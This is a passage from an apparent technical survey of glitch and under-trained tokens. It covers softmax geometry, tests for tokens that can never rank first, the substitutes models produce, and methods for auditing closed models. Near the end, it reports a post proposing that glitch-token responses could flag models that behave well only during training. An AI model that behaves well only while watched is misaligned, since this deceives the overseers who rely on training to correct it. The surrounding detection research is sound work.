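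A more direct test would compare tokens of equal length. OLMo's token counts are public, so one could check whether the model miscounts the letters in rare ten-letter words more often than in common ones. If it does, under-training contributes to the errors. If the error rates are equal, the length task measures something else, and an auditor looking for under-trained tokens should leave it out.

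## What a token's position says about the model's output probabilities

A model may fail to repeat a token because of the input vector it uses to read the token or the output vector it uses to write it. Whether the model can ever produce the token depends largely on the output vectors, and short proofs settle parts of that question. The model's response to a prompt containing the token depends on the input vector and on every layer between input and output. Even in a tied model, which uses the same vector for reading and writing, knowing that vector's position may be enough to answer one of these questions but not the other.

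### A token at the mean

Suppose a model has $n$ tokens, no bias terms and a final state $h$. Let $\mu$ be the centroid of the output vectors. Its dot product with $h$ is the average logit:

$$\mu \cdot h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j \cdot h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j.$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it gives

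$$e^{\mu \cdot h} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{z_j} = \frac{Z}{n},$$

where $Z$ is the softmax denominator. A token whose output vector is exactly $\mu$ has the probability $e^{\mu\cdot h}/Z$, which is therefore at most $1/n$ for every possible $h$. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the limit is 0.002%, the same as picking a token at random.

*Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Hewitt, 2021) uses this argument to choose vectors for words added to a trained model. In the earlier three-token example, the mean of the output vectors is (1/3, 2/3). When $h = (2, 1)$, a fourth token with this vector has a logit of 4/3 and a probability of 12.0%, below the limit of 25%. If $h$ is ten times longer, the probability falls to about one in 17 million, because the gap between the average logit and the highest one grows with the length of $h$.

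Few tokens lie exactly at the mean. For a token at an offset $\delta$ from it, so that $w_i = \mu + \delta$, the same steps give

$$p_i \le \frac{e^{\delta \cdot h}}{n}.$$

The product $\delta\cdot h$ is the amount by which the token's logit exceeds the average logit. One can tighten the limit by applying Jensen's inequality only to the other tokens, which gives, for large $n$, approximately $p_i/(1-p_i) \le e^{\delta\cdot h}/n$. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the token needs at least these values:

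| Probability | $\delta\cdot h$, simple limit | $\delta\cdot h$, tighter limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 15.4 |

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A token with $\delta\cdot h = 12$ will still be improbable if another token's logit is 20 above the average.

The limit also depends on how long the final state is. In GPT-2 small, where the untrained tokens lie about 1.5 from the centroid, a final state with a component of 6.6 along $\delta$ raises the simple limit to 50%. Being closer to the centroid than other tokens therefore doesn't stop a token from being probable. The limit doesn't apply to the very small distances measured in GPT-J (about 0.06 for " SolidGoldMagikarp"), because these are distances between input vectors, which the model doesn't use for scoring.

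### The mean and the origin

A token with an output vector near zero can behave in the opposite way. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 small as single tokens and gave them small random vectors, the default in a widely used software library at the time. The model then continued the prompt "Dogs are great because they are" with "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Frodo Aragorn".

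This happened because GPT-2 small often gives all its ordinary tokens large negative logits, while a vector near zero always has a logit near 0. If all 50,257 logits were −20, one added token with a zero vector would get 99.99% of the probability. A token added at the mean would have a logit of −20 like the others and get 0.002%. When Hewitt placed the new tokens near the mean, the model wrote an ordinary sentence. GPT-2 large does not have this problem because its logits are less negative.

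The softmax function ignores any constant added to all logits, so the negative logits had caused no problems before. But they show that the origin can lie outside the cloud of output vectors, while the centroid is always inside it. A short output vector therefore does not indicate that a token is improbable.

### Averages of a few tokens, and corners

The same argument works for a token at the centre of a cluster. If a token's output vector is the average of $m$ other tokens' vectors, its probability is at most $1/m$ of their combined probability, and therefore at most $1/(m+1)$. For a cluster of 50, this limit is about 2%, nearly a thousand times the limit at the centre of GPT-2's vocabulary. But the token can never be the single most likely token, because its logit is the average of the other members' logits, and at least one of those must be at least as high.

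The average need not be an even one. Suppose $w_i = \sum_j a_j w_j$, where the weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1. Then the token's probability is exactly

$$p_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,a_j},$$

the weighted geometric mean of the other tokens' probabilities. In the example above, " cat", " dog" and " attRot" have 63.5%, 23.4% and 1.2% once the fourth token is present, and the cube root of their product is the 12.0% found before.

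A token in this position can come quite close to being the most probable. Its probability can reach 48.6% if 99% of the weight is on one neighbour and 1% on another token, but one of those two will always be at least as probable.

The convex hull of the output vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. Its corners, or vertices, are the tokens whose vectors are not weighted averages of the others. Each vertex lies farther out than every other token in some direction, and its probability approaches 100% as $h$ grows in that direction. " attRot", at (−1, 1), is a vertex. It gets 1.3% when $h = (2, 1)$ but 99.99% when $h = (-5, 0)$. If the model never produces final states that point that way, " attRot" will stay improbable in practice, even though the geometry allows it a high probability.

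Tokens with identical output vectors share one position and always get equal probabilities, unless the model adds different biases to them. For example, the 478 placeholders in MiniCPM5-2B have identical output vectors, so without such biases, none can have a probability above 1/478, or about 0.21%.

### Stolen probability in small models

In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general theorem that if a token's output vector lies in the interior of the convex hull, then for any final state $h$ its probability is no higher than that of at least one token on the hull. An interior point is never the farthest point in any direction, so for every $h$ another token lies farther in that direction and has a higher logit.

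The concern is with predictable phrases that end in a fairly rare word, such as "the United States of America". If "America" were an interior point, the model could not make it the most probable next word even after "the United States of".

To see whether this happens, they trained two kinds of small recurrent models, an older design than the Transformer, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. One kind, AWD-LSTM, has an ordinary softmax output. The other, a mixture of softmaxes (MoS), averages several softmax distributions. They divided each vocabulary into interior words and the rest, recorded the highest probability that each word ever reached in the training text, and averaged this over the 500 words with the highest values in each group:

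| Model | Dimensions | Words classed as interior | Average maximum, interior | Average maximum, other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

The interior words were partly predictable. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, gave them an average maximum probability of 12.5% to 30.9%. When Demeter and colleagues mixed trigram predictions into the 100-dimensional MoS model where an interior word was likely, perplexity on those words in the test text fell from 645.6 to 306.7. Perplexity over all words fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

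The counts of interior words are less certain. The exact calculation was too slow above about ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method and set its tolerance to the lowest value that classed at least 1,000 words as interior. They validated this method only in up to ten dimensions. Interior words tend to have shorter vectors, and among words with vectors of similar length, the average maximum probability was 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, although the comparison seems to cover all such words, not only the top 500.

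The 40.0% in the last row is also suspiciously high. In a single softmax without bias terms, an interior word's probability must stay below 50% because some other word is always more probable. Averaging several softmaxes can't raise it above that limit. An average so close to 50% may mean that the method misclassified some words.

### An exact test on public models

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximation with an exact test. They call a token "unargmaxable" if no final state gives it the highest score. Token $t$ can rank first if some $h$ satisfies

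$$(w_t - w_i)\cdot h + (b_t - b_i) > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the bias of token $i$. Each condition limits $h$ to one side of a flat boundary, and linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, can determine whether any $h$ satisfies them all.

The exact method is slow for a whole vocabulary, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search:

1. Set $h$ to the token's own output vector.
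2. Find the token with the highest logit. If it is $t$, stop, since $t$ can rank first.
3. Otherwise, reflect $h$ across the boundary between $t$ and the winner, so that $t$ now beats that rival.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 2,500 times, and pass the tokens that never won to the exact test.

For example, let $t$ have the vector (1, 0) and another token $u$ have the vector (2, 1). When $h = (1, 0)$, $t$ has a logit of 1 and $u$ has a logit of 2, so $u$ ranks first. Reflection moves $h$ to (0, −1), where $t$ has a logit of 0 and $u$ has a logit of −1, so $t$ ranks first. A token can therefore rank below another when $h$ points along its own vector and still rank first for a different $h$.

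They tested 150 public models, and 13 had at least one unargmaxable token:

| Models | Tested | With unargmaxable tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 0 |

The affected tokens were very rare. Grivas and colleagues found 427 different ones. Most were single characters or garbled strings, and only two were recognisable word stems. One of these, "erecti", was left over from merging and occurred only in misspellings and rare medical word forms. The researchers concluded that the problem was unlikely to harm translations.

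GPT-2 has dozens of confirmed under-trained tokens, yet for each of them there is a final state that would make it the most probable next token. The quick search for such states needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average in the language models. The existence of these states is a strong argument against the convex hull as a general explanation of glitch tokens. If GPT-2 can't write " TheNitrome", its layers must be failing to produce a suitable final state when the model is prompted for that token.

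### Dimensions, bias terms and normalised states

Demeter and colleagues used models with at most 200 dimensions, while Grivas and colleagues tested models with at least 256. To be interior, a token's vector must be a weighted average of other tokens' vectors in every dimension at once, which becomes less likely as dimensions are added. For 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions. It is therefore surprising that Demeter and colleagues found thousands of interior words at 200 dimensions, unless training had arranged the vectors very differently from random ones.

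The arrangement of the output vectors can matter more than their number of dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for every token to rank first. If the output vectors are different points on a circle, a final state that points along a token's vector gives that token the highest score. Changing the length of the final state can then set that token's probability anywhere between $1/n$ and 100%, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

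Among the translation models, too, small "student" models were easier to verify than their teachers, even though they had a quarter as many dimensions. In one Edinburgh group, three models that differed only in their random starting values had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact test.

The circle argument also holds for a sphere in any number of dimensions. *Gemma 4*'s vectors all have the same length by construction, so if it scores tokens with them, every token with a distinct vector can rank first. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that the output vectors of language models generally lie near a sphere. If so, interior tokens should be rare, because a token would have to be noticeably closer to the centre than its neighbours to be interior.

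Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that a model can express accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once, even if its output vectors are random.

Bias terms weaken the theorem. With them, the limit for an offset token becomes

$$p_i \le \frac{e^{\delta\cdot h + b_i - \bar b}}{n},$$

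where $\bar b$ is the average bias. Demeter and colleagues argued that interior words stay bounded because a bias changes the comparison only by a constant factor. That is true, but a large enough factor can put an interior token first. In the four-token example, a bias of 3 would raise the logit of the token at the mean from 1.33 to 4.33 and its probability from 12% to 73%. The biases in their 100-dimensional MoS model were much too small for this, averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the rest.

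A bias can also keep a vertex from ranking first if the model can't produce a final state long enough to overcome it. All 13 affected translation models had bias terms, but so did more than a hundred of the unaffected ones.

Most current models normalise the final state, which limits its length. In the simpler form of normalisation, a state with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt d$ before the learned multipliers apply, or 64 when $d$ is 4,096. If the multipliers are all 1 and the vocabulary is the size of GPT-2's, a token can reach 50% probability only if it is at least $10.1/64 \approx 0.16$ from the mean output vector. Without biases, fixing the length doesn't change which tokens can rank first, as long as the states can still point in every direction.

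GPT-2's normalisation removes that freedom because it adds a learned constant to every final state, which changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, exactly as a bias would. Suppose the final state is a vector of length $\sqrt2$ plus the constant (3, 0). Its first entry is then always at least 1.59, so the logit of " attRot" is always at least 3.17 below that of " cat", and its probability never exceeds 4%. " attRot" is still a vertex and would pass the exact test, which allowed every entry of the final state to vary between −100 and 100. GPT-2 may therefore have tokens that can never rank first, whatever final state it produces.

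### Random directions in GPT-J

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested the hull explanation on GPT-J, and the results seemed to support it. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 were not outermost in any of three million random directions. These 510 included 64% of the "truly weird" tokens (85 of 133) but only 1% of the whole vocabulary. In a control with random vectors, every token was outermost at least 16 times.

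A token near the centre would fail this test even if it were a vertex. Along a random direction, the positions of tokens at distance 1 from the centroid have a standard deviation of about 1, and the outermost of 50,000 is typically about 4.2 from the centroid. For a token at distance 0.063, the standard deviation is only 0.063, so it would have to be 67 standard deviations out to be the outermost. No realistic number of random directions would include such a case. The search by Grivas and colleagues can find it because it looks for a direction that favours that particular token instead of sampling directions at random.

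The post also assumes that GPT-J scores tokens with the vectors it tested, but GPT-J is untied, meaning it uses separate tables for input and output vectors. Central tokens were concentrated among the failures, which suggests that the test used the input table. If so, the test provides no evidence about which tokens GPT-J can produce.

The post's author guessed that a model places unseen tokens in the interior so that it never predicts them. Training can achieve the same result by pushing the tokens' output vectors away from the usual final states, as it appears to do in GPT-2 XL. Tokens with such vectors may well be vertices and still have negligible probabilities.

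### "Distribute" and "disperse"

None of this says what a model will write instead. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a post from February 2023, compared the probabilities that several GPT-3 models gave to the next token after a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The prompt ended with "The word is" and an opening quotation mark:

| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
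| --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | 0.0000004% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The two text-davinci models are fine-tuned versions of code-davinci-002. That base model wrote both "disperse" and "distribute", with almost equal probabilities for their beginnings, and each fine-tuned version consistently wrote one of them. The unrelated base model davinci gave both words very low probabilities. The substitute was stable within a model because fine-tuning had given one word a very high probability, and it differed between models partly because they came from different base models.

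The tuned versions presumably had almost the same input vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp", since the token is unlikely to have occurred much in their fine-tuning data. If so, we could at best have predicted from the token's position that both words were candidates, and later training determined which one the model produced.

The resemblance between tuned and base models was weaker elsewhere. The most likely output of the tuned model text-curie-001 was "Go", to which its base model curie gave 2.79% and every other base model less than 0.01%. But text-ada-001's most likely output, "Re", had a probability of 0.30% in ada and 0.20% in davinci, which barely distinguishes the two. For text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, no base model was a clearly closer match than the others.

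The post suggests that the substitute depends on where the token's random starting vector lay. Models that share that starting vector would then make the same substitution. However, a base model and its tuned versions also share all of their pretraining, so comparing them can't show which of the two is the cause. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that models trained on exactly the same data still produce distinguishable outputs. Details of training other than the text can therefore leave lasting differences, though the study was not about glitch tokens. One could test the idea directly by training several models on the same data from different starting values and asking each to repeat the same untrained tokens.

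### Whether neighbours predict the substitute

If the model confuses a token with whatever word lies closest to it, the nearest neighbours of the input vector should predict the substitute. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for "distribute", because GPT-3's embeddings are not public. The substitutes that Rumbelow and Watkins collected suggest that it would work only for some tokens:

| Token | Substitutes | Apparent link |
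| --- | --- | --- |
| " InstoreAndOnline" | "Institute", "Instruction" | spelling |
| " Skydragon" | "Dragons", "Spirits", "STRONGHOLD" | meaning, at least for "Dragons" |
| " largeDownload" | "Blurp", "Blurf", "Blunt" | none |
| " guiActiveUn" | "reception" | none |

When the word a model substitutes for a token shares its spelling or theme, the model has probably learned something about the token, and the token's neighbours may reflect this. An untrained token's neighbours don't reflect anything learned about it. In GPT-J, the untrained tokens near the centroid have similar lists of neighbours. A method based on those lists would predict much the same substitute for all of them, but ChatGPT turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " Smartstocks" into "Followers". GPT-3's vectors may have been arranged differently, but closeness to the centroid alone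 can't explain such specific answers.

Tokens that lie close together can still give the model very different inputs, because many models rescale each vector before the first attention step. For example, two untrained tokens with the tiny input vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart, but if the model rescales both to length $\sqrt2$, they are 2 apart. The direction left over from random initialization would then matter much more than expected from the distances in the embedding table. This could explain why untrained tokens have different but stable substitutes in models where their input vectors are very short. This explanation is less plausible for GPT-J, where the tokens' vectors share a large common part that rescaling would preserve.

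Copying also depends on a path from the input vector to the output vectors. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and promote the token that followed it. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* examined how these heads behave in GPT-2 small when the prompt asks for an anomalous token. In a simplified picture, copying adds $Me_t$ to the final state, where $e_t$ is the input vector of the token in the prompt and $M$ is a learned matrix. The logit of each candidate $j$ then rises by

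$$w_j \cdot M e_t.$$

For a familiar token, training has adjusted $M$ and the output vectors so that the score for token $j$ is highest when $j = t$. Training has not done this for an untrained token, so the highest score may go to any token whose output vector happens to fit, even if only because that vector is long. Predicting which token the model will produce instead requires at least $M$ and the output table, as well as the neighbours of $e_t$. A real model is more complicated because it has many such paths, with non-linear steps between them.

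Later training can completely override the original association. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give chosen outputs in response to under-trained tokens, as a hidden mark of ownership. Even without such deliberate training, the word a model substitutes for a token may change. Within a couple of weeks, ChatGPT's answer for " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406", and later the model stalled.

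Not every token has a stable substitute. Willison (2025) notes in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that DeepSeek's models took the token " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

### Different answers at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model's answers varied at temperature 0 because of rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. When rounding to three digits after each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Hardware that splits the work differently from one run to the next can therefore produce slightly different logits. These differences change the answer only if the two highest logits are nearly equal.

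Their examples look like such near-ties. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta wrote "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. The two answers share their first two words, so a single reversal at the third word could account for the whole difference. For "StreamerBot", the insult and the evasive reply differ from the first word.

In the probabilities from code-davinci-002, "dis" and "dist" were nearly tied, with logits 0.021 apart. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.016 apart, so rounding could plausibly reverse the order if the model used this format and its logits were in that range. But the varying answers came from a different model, and the tuned versions of code-davinci-002 had no near-tie at that point. Rumbelow and Watkins published no logits for the varying answers.

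They also suggested that when the model has no learned response to an input, it becomes maximally uncertain, which brings the logits close together. But general uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a near-tie between the top tokens. A model might give one token 10% and spread the rest over thousands of others, in which case it is very uncertain but one token is still clearly the most likely. It might also give two tokens 49.9% each, which is a near-tie with little uncertainty about the other tokens.

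Glitch tokens probably make unconfident predictions more common. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) searched GPT-4's vocabulary for anomalies by looking for low-confidence single-token predictions, and flagged 413 major and 65 minor ones. The search did not measure whether the top two logits were close enough for rounding to matter.

The rounding explanation would be easy to test on an open model. One could run each prompt many times, record the two highest logits at the point where the answers diverge, and compare the results with those for ordinary prompts whose top two logits are equally close. If rounding is the whole cause, answers to both sets of prompts should vary equally often.

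The embeddings alone can't predict when two tokens will tie for the highest probability. The gap between two tokens' logits is $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their output vectors and $h$ is the final hidden state, so tokens with nearly identical output vectors are almost tied for any $h$. Untrained tokens may often have such similar vectors in a model that shares its input and output embeddings, but they usually rank too low for the tie to affect the answer. A tie at the top depends on $h$, which depends on the prompt and all the layers.

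### From limits to forecasts

From the output vectors alone, an auditor can calculate an upper limit on a token's probability for final states of a given length, and prove whether the token can ever rank first. In language models, these results rarely rule a token out. To forecast a token's actual probability, the auditor also needs the final states the model produces. In practice, the auditor can run ordinary text and repetition prompts through the model, save the final states, and calculate the highest probability each token reaches. Ordinary text shows how strongly the model suppresses the token, and repetition prompts show whether the model can overcome that suppression when the token is the right answer.

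The input vector of a token in the prompt allows only a broad prediction of the model's output. The model is unlikely to repeat the token accurately if the vector carries little information of its own, and it is more likely to give an answer related to a particular word if the vector is close to that word's. Whether the model outputs "distribute", stalls or insults the user depends on its layers and later training, and the only reliable way to find out is to run it.

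## Checking a model whose weights are not public

An auditor of a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude has only the model's answers and, if the developer publishes it, the tokenizer, so the auditor can't rank tokens by their vectors or save the final states. The answers and tokenizer are enough to find and confirm many glitch tokens, but they give only a rough estimate of how many there are.

### From the tokenizer to a shortlist

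The indirect procedure has five steps:

1. Get the model's tokenizer, or find an open model that shares it.
2. Shortlist the tokens most likely to be under-trained. Good candidates are tokens that fail in open models with the same vocabulary, and long tokens that are part of even longer ones.
3. Ask the closed model to copy each candidate exactly. Check first that the tokenizer encodes the string as a single token in that prompt, since a missing space can split it.
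4. Repeat each request in new conversations and with different wording.
5. Give the same model some ordinary tokens, and give the candidates to a model with a different tokenizer.

If the model under test also fails on ordinary tokens, the prompt may be too hard. If another model also fails on the candidate strings, the strings may be hard to copy. If only the model under test fails, and only on the candidates, the tokens are probably the cause.

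Land and Bartolo tested models from three companies in this way. They disguised the copying task as a programming chore in which the model had to put each password in a list on its own line. The prompt warned that any change to a password would break the user's application. They put a label such as "Mistral:" in front of some tokens because models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with ordinary tokens. They found that many other prompts also work, but the code format produces fewer false alarms.

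Candidates for testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative", came from open models that use the same vocabulary or an extension of it. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these. Some wrote a different string and then could not tell it from the original, while others fell into repetition. GPT-4o's vocabulary had other problem tokens. One of them, "頃", seemed to make the model end its answer.

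They had less information about Anthropic's models. The company's developer tools included a tokenizer for Claude 2, so they looked for long tokens inside longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these candidates. None caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which is consistent with a note in Anthropic's code that the old tokenizer is not accurate for them.

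A model's failures can also be evidence of which tokenizer it uses. A leaked early version had suggested that Mistral's "medium" model might derive from Llama 2 70B, and the model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2. This is evidence that the two models share a vocabulary, but it doesn't prove that they share weights, because a new model trained with Llama 2's tokenizer might fail on the same strings. Mistral's "large" model sometimes answered with internal control markers, which later turned up in the tokenizer of another Mistral model.

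Without a related open model, the auditor has to search more widely. The post *SmartyHeaderCode* describes a search through tokens 98,000 to 99,999 of GPT-4's vocabulary, limited to tokens made of Roman letters and spaces to avoid confusion from punctuation. Late entries are not necessarily rare, since the first few searched include " collage", " cannons" and " Pikachu". If the provider returns probabilities, the auditor can also look for low-confidence predictions, as Waligóra did with GPT-4.

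### How many repeats, and which controls

A few failures are weaker evidence than they look. If a model copies a token correctly with probability $q$, it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ for which this is still at least 5% is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This gives 53% for four attempts and 14% for 20. So a model that has failed all four attempts might still succeed about half the time. The attempts must also vary in wording, because repeating one prompt at temperature 0 mostly tests whether the answer is stable.

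Zhang and colleagues' results for ten OpenAI models show why the controls matter. The model o3-mini repeated only 33.1% of the Chinese spam tokens correctly, but it also failed on 10.4% of the normal ones. The spam phrases are also harder to explain than normal phrases, whatever the tokenizer. GPT-4 Turbo, which splits them into smaller pieces, explained 72.2% of them and 86.1% of the normal tokens, a gap of 14 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was 44 points, so roughly 30 of those points probably come from the tokens rather than the difficulty of the phrases. GPT-4 Turbo had no gap on repetition, so repetition is the cleaner test.

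If another model grades the answers, its vocabulary should also differ from that of the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary contains none of the spam tokens they were testing. *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* describes a company that used GPT-5.2 both to produce answers and to grade them. When an answer contained one of these tokens, the grader wrote an apparently endless run of invisible control characters.

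### What GPT-5's translations reveal about its training

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with the same vocabulary as GPT-5, so its public weights could be used to choose candidate glitch tokens for GPT-5. A test published that September began with an Abkhaz word for "population" that has its own token. When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token even though it failed to repeat it.

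The main test used the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest input vectors in gpt-oss, many of them spam phrases. Each model had to translate every token into English and name its language, with four attempts per token. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as the control and always answered correctly. The published results cover 49 tokens:

| Model | Correct at least twice | Correct once | Never correct |
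| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 18 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 7 | 26 |

The write-up concludes that the recognised tokens occurred in the models' training text. This inference is reasonable when a translation is specific. For example, GPT-5 described a token meaning "watch explicit videos for free" as Chinese text about watching something, and listed some of the characters. It could hardly have given this answer if training had never updated the token's input vector.

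The scoring leaves some room for lucky guesses, however. All the tokens were Chinese, so a model that always guessed "Chinese" would have named every language correctly. The test also accepted "Japanese". The results don't separate naming the language from translating the phrase. Including unfamiliar tokens from other languages would have shown how often the models guess.

The write-up also concludes, much less convincingly, that the unrecognised tokens were unlikely to have been in the training data. The smaller gpt-oss model recognised more tokens than the larger one, and GPT-5 nano recognised more than GPT-5 mini. If the models in each family trained on similar text, something other than the training data must have caused these differences. The tokens' long vectors in gpt-oss also suggest that they occurred in training, so GPT-5 may have seen many of the tokens it could not translate.

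The recognised tokens generally had more search hits on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Across the tokens, the number of hits and the number of correct answers had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.448. This measure compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. GitHub may have been a source of the training text, but phrases that are common there are probably common elsewhere on the web too, so recognition doesn't show where the text came from.

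Some of the GitHub pages were spam, and others were lists of phrases for content filters to block. A model could therefore have learned the name of an adult website from one of these lists. The test is good evidence that OpenAI's models trained on some of these strings, but it can't show whether they trained on the websites or how much of the data was spam.

### Identifying the base model behind a product

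A model's failure to repeat a glitch token suggests which tokenizer it uses, and its specific wrong answer can be evidence of which base model it came from. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* used answers to " SolidGoldMagikarp" to compare fine-tuned models with five base models. A base model was the likely parent if it gave an unusually high probability to the fine-tuned model's preferred token.

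The size of the gap between the best match and the runner-up varies enormously:

| Fine-tuned model | Its preferred token | Best match | Runner-up | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002, 32.04% | davinci, 0.037% | 860 |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.0072% | 390 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
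| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.0065% | 2.5 |
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |

The first two matches are convincing. The post also accepts babbage as the parent of text-babbage-001 but finds no parent for text-davinci-001, although the ratio is 2.5 in both cases. The match between text-davinci-001 and babbage is almost certainly an accident, since the names suggest different families, so a ratio of 2.5 is not enough by itself to identify a parent. The smaller models give some evidence as a group, because text-ada, text-babbage and text-curie all matched the base model with the corresponding name. With five candidates each, this would happen by chance once in 125 times.

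One reader warned against trusting such methods without measuring their false positives and false negatives on models of known origin. The test should also include unrelated models trained on similar text. Suzuki and colleagues found that models trained on identical data remain distinguishable, which is encouraging but does not show that glitch tokens are the best way to tell them apart.

The post's larger aim was to detect dangerous models early in training. It suggested that models which have learned to behave well only during training might respond to unfamiliar inputs in a similar, recognizable way, and that developers could stop a training run when they saw this response. Another reader objected that the experiment may have picked up meaningless differences in the models' random starting values. A method that detects such differences could tell any two models apart without showing which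 is dangerous.

### Spam tokens in the answers of 2026 models

In 2026 users began to see the same spam phrases in answers to prompts that did not contain them. *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* describes a January case in which GPT-5.2 wrote a valid command and then added a Chinese gambling term. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, posted by Ryan_Rosztoczy1 in February, reports lottery phrases in code written by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another user in that thread saw them with GPT-5.3-Codex only in long conversations, and did not see them when the same task ran on the previous version. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports the problem in GPT-5.4, and *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* reports it in scheduled tasks.

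*为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and said they expected a future model update to fix it. In mid-August the phrases appeared in ChatGPT's conversation titles. By September they had become rarer in titles and had almost vanished from answers.

爱范儿 suggests that the model that writes the titles sometimes fails to stop at the end and then adds a token it has never learned to interpret. The failure to stop fits the reports well, since the phrases usually appear where the model should have stopped or called a tool. One title continued into what looked like the model's reasoning about how long the title should be. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a user could no longer reproduce the problem after removing two settings for tool calls, though this may have been a coincidence.

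These tokens were probably correct answers somewhere in training. Training normally makes a token that is never correct extremely improbable, yet in the January case the model chose a spam token even at temperature 0. Some of the additions also fit the title. One title about educational qualifications ended with an Armenian word stem for "level", and one about comics included the Kannada word for "picture". However, an unusual final state could also favour a token that was never correct.

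The vocabulary can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4.1 has the same spam tokens and, according to the January report, never showed the problem. Something in the newer models or the way they run seems to cause the failure, while the vocabulary lets a whole gambling slogan appear in one step.

爱范儿 reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT still showed the older symptom, giving unrelated answers when asked to repeat or explain two of the spam tokens. The article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

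### Ruling out look-alikes

A strange answer is not enough to identify a glitch token. If a vocabulary entry is the cause, the fault should recur in other prompts that contain the token and usually disappear when a small spelling change splits the string into ordinary tokens. Claude Opus 5's "see the below" behaviour, which users described as a glitch, does not fit this pattern.

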